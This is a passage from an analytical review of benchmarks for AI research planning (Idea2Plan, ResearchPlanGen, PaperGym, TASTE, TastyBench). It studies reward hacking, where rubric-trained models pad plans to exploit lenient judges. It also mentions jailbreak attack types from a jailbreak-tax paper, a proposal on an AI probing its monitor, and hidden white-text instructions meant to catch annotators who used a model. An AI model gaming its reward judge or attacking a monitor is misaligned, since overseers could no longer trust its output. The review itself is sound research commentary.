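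To check the preparation, eight volunteer AI experts each chose a paper from their own area and rated the extracted plan and the rubric from 1 to 5. Huang and colleagues take the ratings as a sign of reasonable quality. At least three of these papers come from other conferences, so the exercise tested the method and not the benchmark's own rubrics. The experts judged only whether the plan matched the paper and whether the rubric covered the essentials of a plan that could have led to that paper. A rubric could get full marks and still fail a different plan that was just as good.

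Huang and colleagues tested the judge model more thoroughly. For each of 30 papers, two people independently marked one model-written plan against every criterion. They agreed on 88.4% of the criteria, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.768. A third person settled the disagreements. Measured against these human marks, o4-mini had an F1 score of 0.887 and GPT-5 had one of 0.937.

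This is good enough for comparing models over 200 papers, but less so for grading a single plan. Two careful people would disagree on six or seven of the 57 criteria in the jailbreak-tax rubric. Every judge model that Huang and colleagues tried also passed criteria that people had failed more often than it failed criteria that people had passed, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high.

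The rubrics may favour OpenAI models in a way the judge test could not detect. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the reference plans and the rubrics and marked the results, and the top-scoring models also come from OpenAI. If o4-mini tends to emphasise what other OpenAI models emphasise, its rubrics would favour them, and human markers applying the same rubrics would not notice. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, since GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model and did worse than DeepSeek-R1 with the one-line prompt. A few rubrics written by people, or by another company's model, would test for it directly.

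### Several sound plans for one idea

The most serious objection is that a paper contains only one of the plans that could have worked. Huang and colleagues wrote the rubric instructions with this in mind, but the instructions do more to improve the wording of questions than to allow for other plans. One of their examples of a poor question is whether the plan includes a jailbreak that fine-tunes the model on "legitimate QA pairs". The improved version requires only a jailbreak that uses fine-tuning, which is clearer, but a plan without any fine-tuning attack still fails.

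Some criteria in the jailbreak-tax rubric follow from the research question, so any good plan should meet them. The tasks need checkable answers so that researchers can tell whether the answers got worse. The plan must measure accuracy after a successful jailbreak and in a model that doesn't refuse, since the tax is the difference between the two. It should also use unrelated tasks to check whether teaching the model to refuse damaged it in general, because the researchers would otherwise wrongly blame the jailbreak for any such damage. GPT-5's plan meets all of these criteria.

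Other criteria just describe what Nikolic and colleagues did. Seven of the 14 methods criteria each require a particular type of attack, such as one that uses a genetic algorithm, one that translates the question into another language, or one that fills the prompt with demonstrations. A good plan needs several different attacks, because the tax might depend on the attack, but it doesn't need these seven. GPT-5 proposed five attacks, and three of them match. The other two are also reasonable to test, but they get no credit. One buries the safety instructions under a long irrelevant text, and the other gets the model to agree to answer before it sees the question.

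A plan's choice of attacks also affects its literature marks. Seven of the 13 literature criteria require covering work on particular ways of attacking a model, so a plan without a genetic algorithm is likely to lose one mark under methods and another under literature. Replacing the seven attack criteria under methods with a single one requiring several different attacks would raise GPT-5's methods score from 64.3% to 87.5% and its total from 70.9% to 75.5%, but would not change its literature marks.

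A few criteria are harder to classify. For instance, one criterion requires a comparison of small and large models. This comparison would be useful, but a plan could answer the main question without it.

The objection weakens the absolute scores more than it weakens large differences between models. With the one-line prompt, GPT-5 scored about 37 points more than GPT-4.1 on methods. Bad luck in guessing a paper's choices should mostly average out over 200 papers, so it can't explain a gap of this size. But a model that regularly prefers unusual methods would consistently lose marks even if its plans were good, while a model that prefers conventional methods would gain. A plan better than the paper's can score no higher than a copy of the paper's plan.

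GPT-5.5 scored 91.8% on methods with search, which suggests that a capable planner can meet most of these criteria from the idea. Perhaps the field usually has one obvious way to develop an idea, in which case the objection matters less than it seems. But the idea also contains part of the answer, because o4-mini is told to keep the paper's core technical approach when it rewrites the abstract, so the score isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

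Other evaluations handle alternative plans differently. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the judge's instructions describe the expert solution as one possible approach and allow other valid choices. *PaperGym* (2026) keeps criteria derived only from the question separate from those that also draw on the reference answer. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* scores how closely a model's ideas match those of a paper's authors and describes the score as a lower bound on the model's competence. An Idea2Plan score can sensibly be read as a lower bound too, although a lenient judge or a padded plan can push it above what the plan deserves.

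### The paper and the original plan

A plan that perfectly matched the reference plan would still not match what the authors planned, because the reference comes from a paper, which is a tidied account of finished work. Authors usually leave out failed attempts and order the experiments to make the argument clearest. They may also have added experiments after seeing the first results, or because a reviewer asked. When o4-mini rewrites this account in the future tense, the result reads like a plan but contains things the authors learned only by doing the work.

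GPT-5's plan left out an analysis of task difficulty. Nikolic and colleagues might have intended that analysis from the start, or they might have thought of it only when some tasks turned out to suffer more than others. If they thought of it later, GPT-5 loses marks for not foreseeing something that they didn't foresee either. The plan template requires the *initial* experiments, while a paper reports the ones its authors eventually kept.

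Hindsight has some value here, because the final design is often better than the first one and a planner who includes the right control from the beginning saves everyone time. A paper is therefore a fair guide to what a finished project should contain, but a poor guide to what the team should do first, which quick trial would show early that the idea fails, or what to try next if it does. In the project on mislabelled customer messages, a careful planner would say what to do if the filter caught almost none of the wrong labels. A paper about the successful version would not need to include this, so a rubric drawn from it would not give credit for it.

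Scores on the resources and ethics section give some direct evidence of what papers omit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans from ICML 2024 papers to make it a better planner, but its score on this section fell from 65.1% to 21.9%. They explain that papers often leave out practical details such as GPU hours, so the model learned to do the same. This omission may also be why o4-mini scored only 51.7% on the section when given the paper. Anyone deciding whether to fund a project would want those details before most others.

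The choice of papers also biases the benchmark, because every idea in it comes from a project that succeeded well enough to earn a distinction at a major conference. Real planners also have to recognise ideas that are not worth pursuing, which Idea2Plan never tests. A model that argued against an idea and proposed a small trial instead of a full study would fail most of the rubric.

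## What training against plan rubrics reveals about them

Training a model to score well on a rubric also tests the rubric. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a judge model scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Over hundreds of rounds, the model drifts towards whatever raises the score most easily, which may be better planning or may be padding. If the score rises but independent judges find the plans no better, the score was measuring something other than the quality of the plans.

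*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a clear example from medical advice. Training a small Qwen model against medical rubrics raised its rubric score on a medical benchmark from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judge models that saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers in about 66% and 94% of pairs. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that prompt.

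Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of such failures. The training judge may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, and a better judge prevents most of these errors. The rubric may also omit something important, such as brevity or factual accuracy, in which case even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answers. In their experiments on medical and scientific questions, strong judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained model, but those without it preferred the untrained one.

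### Ten criteria, seven guidelines and a word limit

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, released in December 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues at Meta apply this kind of training to research plans. They built their dataset, ResearchPlanGen, from published papers. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model, picks out up to three insights from each paper and writes a research goal, 15 criteria and a reference plan for each insight. Claude-4-Sonnet then cuts the criteria to ten and chooses the best of these sets. The machine learning part of the dataset has 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing. Other parts cover medicine and preprints from eight fields.

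In principle, the planner must find the approach as well as the steps, because it receives a goal with its constraints, whereas Idea2Plan supplies an idea. In practice, a goal can contain much of the approach. One goal is to develop a framework that improves the documentation language models read before using software tools. It already specifies that the framework should revise the documentation repeatedly, using feedback from the models' own attempts. The planner still has to work out how to vary those attempts and when to stop revising.

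The judge is a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, the model before training. It has access to the rubric and the reference plan, which the planner doesn't, and Goel and colleagues reason that this makes checking a plan easier than writing one. For each criterion, the judge lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. The guidelines require that part to cover everything in the criterion, give specific details, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid unnecessary cost and effort, raise no ethical problems, and fit the rest of the plan. The criterion counts as met only if the judge lists no violations.

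This rule is strict. If part of a plan had an 85% chance of satisfying each guideline, independently of the others, it would satisfy all seven only 32% of the time. A plan that scores 30% may therefore have left out much less than 70% of what it needed.

The model can think for as long as it likes, but its final plan may not exceed 750 words. In early runs, training made the plans much longer, because both rubrics and judge models tend to favour length. The reward is:

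reward = (criteria satisfied / 10) − (1 if the plan breaks the length or format rules)

A plan that satisfies six criteria in 740 words earns 0.6. The same plan at 760 words earns −0.4.

### Better plans that are harder to carry out

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three of the experts reviewed each goal, spending 45 minutes apiece, or 225 hours in all. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

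| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to an average graduate student | 70.0 |
| Meeting the requirements in the goal | 77.1 |
| Soundness, such as checks for rival explanations | 72.5 |
| Predicted outcomes if someone followed the plan exactly | 73.4 |
| Clarity about what to do, how and why | 43.7 |
| Feasibility, with few unnecessary steps | 36.4 |

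The rubric passed the basic test, since people who had no part in the training also judged the trained model's plans to be better. But the model lost slightly on clarity and by a larger margin on feasibility, the two criteria that matter most to whoever has to carry out the plan. The experts could also only predict the outcomes, because nobody ran the plans.

Goel and colleagues suspect that the plans became more complicated because the training judge was poor at grading cost and effort. The criteria probably contributed too. In a side experiment, they trained a smaller model on both the criteria and the guidelines, and compared this with training it on the guidelines alone. A jury of three models preferred the plans from the combined training in 63.4% of comparisons but found them more feasible in only 16.2%. Having to meet ten specific criteria encourages a planner to add steps, and only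 one of the seven guidelines clearly discourages it.

All three experts chose the trained model's plan on 31 goals and rejected it on two. This agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the 70% figure. If every expert had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, all three would have chosen it on about 34 goals in 100 and rejected it on about three. The study gives good evidence that the trained model's plans are better on average, but much weaker evidence about which plan is better for a particular goal.

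The experts also judged 84% of the criteria at least necessary for a good plan. This is encouraging, but they rated only the criteria on the list, so their ratings cannot show what the list lacks. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, the experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

After catching an annotator using a language model in a pilot of the human study, the team hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to detect anyone who pasted the task into a model.

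### What happened after step 120

During training, Goel and colleagues also scored the plans with Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger judge than the one supplying the rewards. Both judges' scores rose for roughly the first 120 steps. After that, the training judge's scores kept rising but Claude's did not. This is over-optimisation, in which further training raises the training judge's scores without a matching gain from a better judge.

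Scores on individual guidelines help locate the problem. Both judges' scores for specificity rose until about step 140, after which only the training judge's kept rising. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the training judge's scores. For cost and effort, the training judge's scores rose steadily while Claude's fell. The team therefore used the model from step 100 for its main results. This avoided the worst of the divergence, but the experts still found that model's plans less feasible, so some of the damage occurred before step 100.

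Weak judges are a known danger because they can be too lenient. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with a panel of three frontier models, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit that the panel refused on 37% of medical criteria and 31% of scientific ones. The ResearchPlanGen judge comes from the same model family, though it graded different answers under different instructions. Goel and colleagues had noticed that small judges were too lenient, so they told theirs to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, which made it stricter.

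The held-out judge wasn't especially reliable either. The team had three judge models compare the same pairs of plans to see how well such models could replace experts.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority of experts (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3 | 0.44 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9 | 0.27 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0 | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2 | 0.30 |

With observed agreement *p*ₒ and chance agreement *p*ₑ, kappa is:

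κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The jury's majority vote agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.297, so chance agreement must be about 56%. Chance agreement is this high because both the experts and the judges usually chose the trained model. The jury's agreement was only 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 44.

The team used Claude-4-Sonnet to choose when to stop and to compare versions of the method, but it had the lowest agreement of the three. It may still be good at noticing needless complexity, but there is little evidence that its overall preferences match experts'.

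Goel and colleagues conclude that the jury is noisy on individual plans but useful in aggregate. This is fair for random errors, and part of the noise comes from the experts, whose majority on any one goal is an uncertain standard. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share. If all three favored unnecessary detail, adding more goals would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

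The judges were also far stricter than the experts about individual criteria. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' decisions to fail a plan on a criterion, but with only 22% to 49% of the decisions to pass it. Goel and colleagues attribute this to how the two groups treated partly satisfied criteria, since the experts tended to pass any criterion the plan addressed, even imperfectly.

On medical goals, Claude gave the trained model a higher rubric score than the untrained one, 43.5% against 38.8%. But when Claude compared the plans directly, using instructions like those given to the experts, it preferred the trained model's plan only 28.5% of the time. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained model's plan in 60.7% and 69.1% of comparisons. No medical experts took part, so the claim that training improved medical plans rests on judge models that disagree.

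### Reference plans that fail their own rubrics

On the machine learning validation set, Claude found that the reference plans satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric criteria. The model that wrote these plans had seen both the paper and the rubric, so they should have satisfied most of the criteria. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which saw neither, satisfied 12.0% before training and 29.7% afterwards.

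Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to Llama-4-Maverick, which wrote the reference plans. They say it left out important details and reasons even when it had the paper, and produced vague summaries. This is plausible, because vagueness violates a guideline, and a plan gets no credit for a criterion it addresses vaguely. The judge's strictness probably lowered the score too. On Idea2Plan, where the judge checks no separate guidelines, a model shown the paper scored far higher.

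The 4B model's lead over the reference plans is poor evidence that it plans better than the researchers whose papers those plans summarise. Another model wrote the reference plans, and the comparison used the score that the 4B model was trained to raise. A better test would be to ask some of the researchers to write 750-word plans themselves and have experts mark them.

Fine-tuning the 4B model directly on the reference plans was even worse, lowering its score from 12.0% to 3.4%, although the model became much better at predicting the text of reference plans it hadn't seen. It copied their style, including the first word, and began to miss even requirements stated explicitly in the goal.

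The best score, 29.7%, also came from a run without the usual penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour; with the penalty, the model reached 23.3%. Removing the penalty gives the model more room both to improve and to exploit the judge. Goel and colleagues report reading the plans and seeing no noticeable exploitation, only more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. Reading the plans would catch nonsense, but it could easily miss three unnecessary experiments in a plan.

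### Criteria that restate the question

A rubric can also give credit for copying the goal. The goal about tool documentation requires the framework to be fully automated, update the documentation from feedback, fix its inconsistencies and errors, handle many tools, and keep up as the tools change. The first five of its ten criteria require the same things. A model could address all five by repeating the goal in the future tense, without proposing a method.

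*PaperGym*, by Yuhan Wang, Zhengxi Lu and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Apple, calls this criterion leakage and defines it as the share of criteria that a reader can infer directly from the question. To measure it, the team gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its rubric and asked, yes or no, whether each criterion could be inferred that way. Besides the ResearchPlanGen data, they tested HealthBench, which covers medical advice, and two sets of scientific questions.

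| Dataset | Criterion leakage (%) | Leaked criteria in a ten-item rubric |
|---|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | 3.73 | 0.4 |
| HealthBench | 11.90 | 1.2 |
| RubricHub Science | 17.39 | 1.7 |
| ResearchQA | 19.22 | 1.9 |
| ResearchPlanGen, machine learning | 31.29 | 3.1 |
| ResearchPlanGen, preprints | 34.10 | 3.4 |

If *L* is the leakage rate and *c* is the chance that the judge credits a restatement, paraphrasing alone scores *L* × *c* on average. If the judge credited every restatement, a paraphrase would score about 31% on ResearchPlanGen's machine learning goals and 4% on PaperGym-20k.

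Leakage also makes planners look more alike. Suppose three criteria in ten are leaked and every planner gets credit for them. A planner that meets five of the other seven scores 80%, one that meets two of them scores 50%, and one that only paraphrases scores 30%. On the seven criteria that require some planning, they score 71%, 29% and 0%.

ResearchPlanGen's guidelines should prevent much of this, because they require details of how to do something and don't accept a bare claim to have handled it. Goel and colleagues' scores suggest that they do. Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-5-Thinking gave the untrained model only 23.2% and 18.1% on machine learning goals. Its plans presumably mentioned most of the stated constraints, so these judges must have given no credit for many restatements. The training judge was more lenient and probably rewarded restatement more.

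Some leaked criteria belong in a rubric. If a goal rules out manual work, a plan that depends on it is a bad plan. The experts found that the trained model met stated requirements more often. Such criteria check whether the planner followed instructions, not whether it could work out something missing from the instructions, and a single score mixes the two.

### Separating the question from the criteria

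To reduce leakage, Wang and colleagues divide each paper into its research goal, background, method and experimental design, leaving out the numerical results. A model writes the question from the goal and background, and the reference plan from the method and experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes ten criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and the reference plan. It merges the lists, ranks the criteria by importance to the reference plan and keeps the top ten.

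The separation isn't complete, since one of the lists comes from the question. When the team trained a small model with each list separately, training on the question-based criteria gave slightly better scores than training on the criteria that also used the reference plan (13.2 against 12.3 for method, and 10.2 against 9.3 for experimental design). Training on the merged list gave the best scores, 14.2 and 10.5. The differences are small, but they suggest that a careful reader of the question can write good criteria without seeing what the paper did.

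The leakage figures warrant some caution because one judge model produced them all and also wrote PaperGym's criteria. Wang and colleagues report no human check. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 31% and 4%, but the exact values could change with a different judge.

A low leakage rate also isn't enough to make a rubric good, because the easiest way to achieve it is to ask about arbitrary choices that nobody could predict. In the project on mislabelled customer messages, a criterion requiring exactly three passes through the data would have no leakage, but a good planner could easily fail it. A criterion requiring a comparison with random removal is much better, because a planner can work out the need for it by thinking about the problem. But a judge asked whether the question implies that comparison might say yes, and so count a test of reasoning as leakage.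 Ideally, a planner could deduce each criterion from the question but not copy it, and the judge's yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Separate scores for method and experiments

A planner may be good at inventing a method and bad at testing it, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues made two benchmarks from papers released after January 2026, with 400 papers each from computer science, economics and physics. In PaperGym-Innov, the model gets the problem and must propose a method, and every criterion is about the method. In PaperGym-Design, the model gets both the problem and the paper's method and must design experiments to test it, so a poor choice of method cannot lower the score for experimental design.

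| Model | Method (%) | Experimental design (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 36.6 | 34.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.1 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.8 | 37.7 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score for method but the lowest of these four for experimental design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores almost seven points lower than GPT-5.1 for method and almost four points higher for experimental design, although it also marked all the answers and may have favoured its own. In ResearchPlanGen, only the general guidelines check experimental design in most cases, according to Wang and colleagues, so a difference like this would be hard to see there.

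### A higher score and a lower opinion

Low leakage did not prevent over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, in two stages, first to imitate a copy of itself that was given the rubric, and then by reinforcement learning with the rubric as the reward. After each stage, three judge models compared its plans for ResearchPlanGen's machine learning goals with the untrained model's plans.

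| Share of comparisons won against the untrained model | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.6 | 68.2 |
| Goal alignment | 66.0 | 71.1 |
| Novel insight | 63.2 | 80.0 |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Execution quality | 71.9 | 66.3 |
| Expected impact | 73.5 | 71.6 |

Over the same stage, the model's rubric score on these goals rose from 6.8% to 8.4%, and its scores on PaperGym's own benchmarks rose too, even though the judges' overall opinion fell. The evidence is indirect, because the team didn't compare the two trained versions with each other and used no human experts, but the losses on soundness and execution are large enough to take seriously.

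Wang and colleagues give two reasons. About 64% of the criteria in their training data concern the method and 36% concern the experiments, so the model earned more reward for novelty than for rigour. It also wrote longer answers to match more criteria, and the added complexity made the plans worse in other respects.

Both reasons depend on how a rubric adds up its criteria. If every criterion is worth the same, a planner can miss the essential one and make up the loss with an easy one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this directly on medical answers, before any training. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

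The remedy proposed there is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 under the usual sum and 54.1 for the untrained model. Its rubric score rose as well. The problem doesn't arise everywhere. In creative and other writing, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time.

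Nobody in that study tried grouping criteria for research plans, but some plan criteria clearly belong together. In the jailbreak-tax project, for example, the plan needs both accuracy measurements to calculate the tax, so a grouped rubric would give no credit for one without the other. Grouping would also make arbitrary criteria more harmful. If the rubric grouped the seven attack types from the published paper, a planner would have to guess all seven to earn any credit, and GPT-5's plan would get none for the three it matched.

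## Comparing plans by expert preference

A rubric fixes in advance what a good plan must contain. An evaluator can instead show an expert two plans and ask which is better. The expert can choose a plan that looks nothing like the published one, and can mark a plan down for needless complexity. Goel and colleagues used such comparisons to check whether training with rubrics had really improved their model's plans.

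Comparing plans can test how well a model writes them or how well it judges them, and the two abilities are easy to confuse. If experts keep choosing one model's plans over another's, the first model is better at writing plans, at least in the experts' view. To test judgment, researchers show a model pairs of finished plans and count how often it picks the one the experts picked. A model that writes well but judges badly could produce twenty plans for a project and fail to pick the best one.

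In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same expert votes to measure how well models write research proposals and how well they judge them. They gave 14 models, and ten agent systems built on two of them, the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published paper, and asked each to propose a new method. Then 105 computer science researchers compared more than 6,000 pairs of proposals without knowing which system had written them. The 14 models also judged the same pairs.

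| Model | Rank as a writer among the 14 models | Rank as a judge | Agreement with the researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 9 | 64.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 3 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 59.5 |

Guessing would score about 50.6%. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between writing and judging is about 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Eleven of the judges score within about three points of each other, so small differences in their ranks mean little, but the eight-point gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro is large for so many pairs. A model's success at writing proposals is therefore a poor predictor of whether it can choose between them. The writing ranks also reflect invention as well as planning, because each system had to come up with the method itself.

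### How TASTE tests judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme released in August, tests only the judging of proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals.

The team started with 93 proposals people had written for the programme, which gives researchers four months for an AI safety project. Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to these proposals, and the team kept 45 questions, including some of its own. For each question, a scaffold around Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals, filtered them to three and condensed each to 200–250 words.

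One of the resulting 135 proposals is to test whether an AI system that works inside monitoring software can pick up clues, such as delays, that would help it attack the monitor. The plan compares three attackers. The first is given only the monitoring rules, the second also gets transcripts of its earlier work inside the software, and the third is given the software's true settings. If even the true settings don't help, the clues can't help much in that environment.

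Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant typical language model output, 3 meant the level of a research scholar, and 5 meant the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Four researchers worked on each question. Working alone, they first scored its three proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores individually. The pairs didn't talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare one researcher's preferences with the other pair's without counting agreement that came from persuasion.

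The team then used the revised scores to choose pairs of proposals for the benchmark. They kept a pair only if the same researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. The proposal with the higher score became the right answer for that pair. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs.

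| Preferences checked against the other pair of researchers | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68 |
| Final benchmark | 77 |

The first four rows cover proposals for the same question. Baig and colleagues credit the rise in agreement from 53% to 68% to discussion combined with the confidence filter, since discussion alone did not raise agreement. Talking to a colleague may mainly have taught researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the discussion did more than pool their opinions. But the 68% comes from 58 comparisons, and one researcher supplied 30 of them.

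The 77% is also an estimate, because for many of the 92 pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. The team therefore drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the one who set the answer. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. Different choices about which pairs to drop would have given between 70% and 82%, and agreement is about 70% without the four most frequent proposals.

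### Model scores on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Most of the others were near the 50% that guessing would give, including Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so their ranking means very little.

Even the top score, Fable 5's roughly 55 correct out of 92 pairs, could be luck. A single model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but if 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would do so about half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

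On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored only 31% when it could see that question. Researchers and models were both told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, since all the proposals answered it well enough. The models still relied mainly on fit to the question in 42% of their explanations for these pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs. Some of the models' shortfall therefore comes from failing to follow an unusual instruction rather than from being unable to recognise a good plan.

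The models also weighed the proposals differently from the researchers. In a separate test, five models judged which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. Their judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models called more novel, but the models gave novelty almost no weight when choosing.

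The wording of the task matters too. In the main test, models had to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%.

The gap between 60% for models and 77% for people does not prove that models judge plans worse than people do. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. An author agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is very little time for deciding what two researchers should do for four months.

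### What filtering for agreement leaves out

Each researcher scored about 54 proposals on average, which gives roughly 14,000 possible pairs across all ten, and the benchmark keeps 92. Being this selective makes sense because a model's answer on a pair can't be used to assess its judgement if experts agree on that pair no more often than chance. But the remaining pairs are an unusual sample of the choices researchers face.

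The benchmark excludes close calls by requiring the two proposals to be at least two points apart, but most of a team's choices are close once it has thrown out its obviously weak proposals. The benchmark also has few excellent proposals. Only eight of its 50 received a 4 or 5 from the researcher who set the answer, so it mostly tests whether a model can tell a weak proposal from an ordinary one.

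The 74 pairs with different questions are a bigger problem for a test of planning. A researcher may prefer one proposal in such a pair because it addresses a better question, even if the other has better experiments. Both proposals should pursue the same goal so that the comparison isolates the plan, but only 18 pairs come close to this.

Confidence is also an imperfect filter. Some researchers call themselves strongly confident more readily than others, and one of the ten determined the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs. A model that tended to prefer the same plans as this researcher would have a considerable advantage. The filter also removes an unusual but correct opinion if the researcher became less sure of it after a sceptical colleague argued against it.

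### Citations as a substitute for experts

A judging test can avoid expert votes if something else shows which project was better. Parv Mahajan and two co-authors tried this in 2025 with *TastyBench*, which uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. They fit a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months,

*C*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*,

where *C* is the number of citations after *t* months, and rank the papers by the slope *b*. A paper that gains six citations a month ranks above one that gains two.

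*TastyBench* collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed a better algorithm for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A model reduced each abstract to a paragraph on the core idea, leaving out the results. A judge model then chose which of two ideas a researcher should pursue, and its choices over many pairs were turned into a ranking for comparison with the citation ranking. This tests how well a model judges research ideas, but the paragraphs are far too short to show whether the experiments were well designed.

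Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, even when explicitly prompted to predict citation velocity. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had the full introduction and methods section, which often contain hints of how well the work turned out, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. Mahajan and his co-authors treat that correlation as a rough minimum for superhuman taste, and conclude only that the models don't have such taste.

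The researchers themselves doubt that citation velocity is a good proxy for a project's quality, since it may depend more on the authors' prestige or access to computing. Every paper in the set describes work that succeeded well enough to publish, so the test can't show whether a model recognises a project that will fail. The 20-citation minimum also makes the task harder, because it removes the papers that the field ignored and leaves only fairly successful ones to compare. There was no human baseline, so nobody knows whether experienced researchers would do better. The poor scores show that these models couldn't predict citations from a short description, but they are weak evidence about research judgement.

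### Human and AI plans under blind review

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues) tested the writing of research plans and compared human and AI judges. The study comes from the Kavli IPMU, a research institute at the University of Tokyo, and its eight projects are in physics and astronomy, not machine learning. But its design isolates planning better than TASTE's, because every planner started from the same expert-written title, background and goal for each project.

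For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan with up to five steps and a time estimate for each. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one in the same format, in a single attempt between June and September 2025. This gave eight human plans and 24 AI plans. ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans so that mistakes wouldn't reveal their origin. Four senior researchers, all co-authors of the study, and two newer models then scored every plan from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, without being told who had written it.

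| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers gave the AI plans an average of 3.51, almost the same as for the human plans. Both AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones. Both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest score, so they didn't favour their own company's model.

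Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias. The scores on the separate criteria support that description, although it treats the human reviewers as the standard and they often disagreed with each other. The AI reviewers' preference was strongest on clarity and structure, where they gave the AI plans nearly full marks, and weakest on whether the methods suited the goal, the criterion that depends most on the science. Rewriting all 32 plans in one style before review would show how much of the extra point comes from presentation.

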